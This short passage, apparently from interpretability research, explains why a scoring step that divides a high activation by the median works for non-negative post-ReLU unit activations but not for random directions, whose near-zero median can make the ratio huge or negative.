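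Researchers would need to change the first step before using the procedure on random directions. That step takes the ratio of a high activation to the median, which makes sense for a unit's activations after a ReLU because they are never negative. Scores along a random direction can be positive or negative, with a median close to zero, so the ratio could be very large or negative whether or not the direction is meaningful.
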